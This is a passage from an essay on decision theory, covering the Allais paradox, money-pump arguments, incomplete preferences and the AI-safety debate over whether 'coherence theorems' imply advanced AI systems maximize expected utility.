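- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

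This person prefers A to B and D to C. Lowering the chance of winning at least $1 million from 100% to 99% reduces a gamble's value to them by 0.0199, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the value by only 0.0021.

Buchak argues that utilities describe what a person wants and probabilities describe what they expect, but that neither determines how much the chance of a great result should count against the risk of a bad one. In her view, rational people may weigh these differently, because the weighing is part of choosing means to their ends, but expected utility theory allows only one way to do it. Buchak also wants to distinguish caring less and less about extra money from disliking risk, a distinction that VNM utility does not make.

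Fairness raises a different difficulty. In an example that the economist Mark Machina published in 1989, a mother has a single treat for Abigail or Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to one of them. If both outcomes have a utility of k, the toss has an expected utility of ½k + ½k = k, so the theory requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to either child. Buchak's formula also gives the toss a value of k, because the mother's concern is not about the risk of a bad outcome.

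Machina continues the story after the coin has landed in Abigail's favour. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat outright. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Her reply depends on remembering the first toss, and whether people with unusual preferences can lose money depends partly on such memory.

### Selling the same thing back

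A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson begins with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. His preferences go in a circle. He prefers the higher rank when two contracts are one rank apart, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays so much more.

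He holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. He preferred each new contract to the one he gave up, but he is now back where he started with $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that a money pump works only on someone who treats each choice as their last. An academic who knew all three offers in advance would swap once and stop at the assistant professorship, because he would see that the second swap leads to the third.

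Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works on people who look ahead. In a version with the three contracts, the dean announces the following offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship for nothing.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship for nothing.

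The academic works backwards from the third offer. He would accept it, so refusing the second means getting the assistant professorship. He prefers the associate professorship to that, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first therefore means getting the associate professorship. He would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor, so he pays, although he could have kept the post for nothing by refusing all three offers.

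He might resolve to refuse every offer, but at the third he would have to turn down a contract he prefers to the one he holds. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that remain, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free. He also thinks it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a dean, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck.

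#### A pump for preferential gaps

A gap in preferences is harder to exploit. Suppose the woman has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the items in either swap, so she may accept both and lose a dollar, but her preferences don't require her to.

Gustafsson therefore adds a principle of caution. One should not continue to a further choice if it might leave one worse off than stopping now and could not leave one better off. Suppose someone makes the woman the following offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

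1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either way. At the third, she takes the album out of caution, because she might otherwise get the album minus a dollar and could not get anything she prefers to the album. At the second, she therefore faces a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and has no preference. At the first, again out of caution, she pays $1 for an egg that was already hers, because she might otherwise pay $2 and could not get anything she prefers to the egg minus $1.

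Thornley replies that she only needs to remember which options she has turned down and never choose anything she likes less than one of them. Having refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2. If she later refuses the album, she will not take the album minus a dollar. Since she knows this in advance, she has no reason to pay at the start.

Thornley proves that this rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards. Memory can therefore protect people with gaps in their preferences without making them act against any preference, whereas the academic, whose preferences go in a circle, had to act against one to keep the resolution. Gustafsson objects that a refused option is no longer available, so letting it influence the next choice is like taking a sunk cost into account. But a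 person with a gap has no preference to guide the choice, and it is hard to see why she should not let the past decide it when she loses nothing by doing so.

#### A pump for the Allais answers

Gustafsson also builds a money pump against people who prefer A to B and D to C. In a version with the four Allais lotteries, a coin toss will give the person C on heads and B on tails. After heads, someone offers D in exchange for C and a small fee. After tails, someone offers A in exchange for B and the same fee. The person accepts either offer.

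Before the swaps, the person had an even chance of C or B, which gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. With the swaps, they have an even chance of D or A, which gives the same overall chances, but they have paid the fee whichever way the coin landed. If they foresee this, they will pay a smaller fee beforehand to avoid the offers.

Someone with Buchak's risk function can also be exploited by this pump. Machina's defence is that the risks a person has already run can matter to what they should do next, as they did for the mother who refused to toss again. On this view, a person holding C after the toss should remember that they might have held B, and stick to the plan that seemed best at the start. Unlike the woman with the egg, they must ignore what they would prefer if they considered only the lotteries in front of them. Gustafsson and Machina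 disagree about whether that is irrational.

### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Thornley disputes an argument by some AI safety researchers that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They reasoned that such systems would avoid *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They also claimed that there are "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides because their preferences between cities go in a circle, and presents this as one instance of a large family of coherence theorems.

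Thornley examined the theorems people had cited for the claim and found that none supports it. Dominated strategies do not appear in the VNM theorem or Savage's. Dutch book arguments, which describe bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It states that a policy for responding to observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

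Money-pump arguments could support the claim that rationality requires the axioms, but they rely on disputable principles and so are not theorems. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with incomplete preferences can reject those arguments too.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. Part of this disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. If it means any proof that an agent who avoids some kind of self-defeating choice must be consistent in some way, there are many. Thornley's criticism applies to the stronger claim that these proofs together show that an agent must maximize expected utility.

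John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a more substantial objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto over trades, and argue that the members would gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose there are two members, with utility functions u and v, and a coin toss will decide which of two trades is offered.

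| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Trade on heads | +3 | −1 |
| Trade on tails | −1 | +3 |
| Average if the committee accepts either trade | +1 | +1 |

With vetoes, the committee refuses both trades and gains nothing. If the members agree before the toss to accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain 1. An agent that always refuses to trade when it has a gap therefore misses a gamble it prefers.

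The example is a good argument against staying put. It does not require the agent to fill the gap in its preferences, since the agent can plan to accept both trades without ranking either trade on its own. But an agent with this plan behaves as if it were maximizing u + v. More generally, if an agent can randomize between its plans, any plan that no other plan beats on every utility function maximizes some weighted sum of those functions. Thornley's critics are therefore right that an observer who sees an agent carry out one good plan can often describe it as a maximizer. However, the weights may differ from one problem to the next, and if they follow no fixed rule, no single utility function will predict how the agent responds to a new set of trades.

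The answer also depends on what preferences are. If they are only patterns in choice, an agent that always chooses the same way between options it had not ranked has complete preferences. If they are judgments, the woman may still be unable to rank the egg and the album after she has taken the album home.

### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of the axioms can also deny that people like the mother violate them. If regret is part of the outcome, as disappointment was for the customer who missed a trip to Paris, then getting nothing in B, after refusing a sure million, is a different outcome from getting nothing in C or D. Suppose ordinary nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1, $5 million has 1.15, and nothing after refusing a sure million has −1. The expected utilities are then 1 for A, 0.995 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.115 for D, so an expected utility maximizer can choose A over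 B and D over C.

The same move works for the mother if "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat outright". But the theorem requires her to rank every lottery over the outcomes. One of these lotteries now yields "Abigail gets the treat outright" if a coin lands heads, and it is hard to know what that would mean.

Redescribing outcomes could also make the theory empty. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that *any* behaviour maximizes some utility function if outcomes are complete histories of the world. The function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does what it in fact does, and 0 to the rest. A robot that only twitches then maximizes expected utility, and so does the academic who paid the dean $60, if he wanted to make exactly those swaps. Shah concluded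 that we cannot infer from the axioms alone that an advanced AI system will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments still imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

To prevent this, Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, as Schwarz reports in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Gustafsson adopts a similar rule and illustrates it with someone whose preferences are apparently circular, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The person may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Since it is rational to care about cowardice, "at home" and "at home as a coward"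 are different outcomes, and the circle disappears. If the person cared only about which trip they had turned down, and not about cowardice or anything else of that kind, Gustafsson would not separate the outcomes, and the circle would remain.

The limit gives the axioms some content, but to apply it we must first decide what it is rational to care about. People will disagree about whether the Allais answers satisfy independence, depending on whether they think it reasonable or foolish to mind getting nothing after turning down a sure million. We cannot use the axioms to settle this, because we need the answer before we can tell whether someone has violated them.

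Schwarz would rather not limit which outcomes can have different utilities. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule, her utility function has to give x and y the same value, so she violates expected utility theory when she pays for x. Schwarz finds this a poor description of her because, although her desire is irrational, she is doing exactly what she should given what she wants.

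He accepts that without a limit the theory makes no predictions about behaviour, but he thinks philosophers and economists are interested in different topics. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they assign utilities to amounts of money and goods, and the Allais answers are evidence against that theory. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's beliefs and goals, whatever those goals are. For that purpose, an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and someone whose only goal is to behave in a certain way promotes that goal by behaving that way.

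Schwarz's position is consistent, but it weakens the case for requiring anyone to have a utility function. If outcomes can include anything, we cannot conclude that the academic is irrational just from seeing him pay the dean. We also need to know that he cares about his contract and his money, not the swaps themselves, and we cannot infer that from the axioms.
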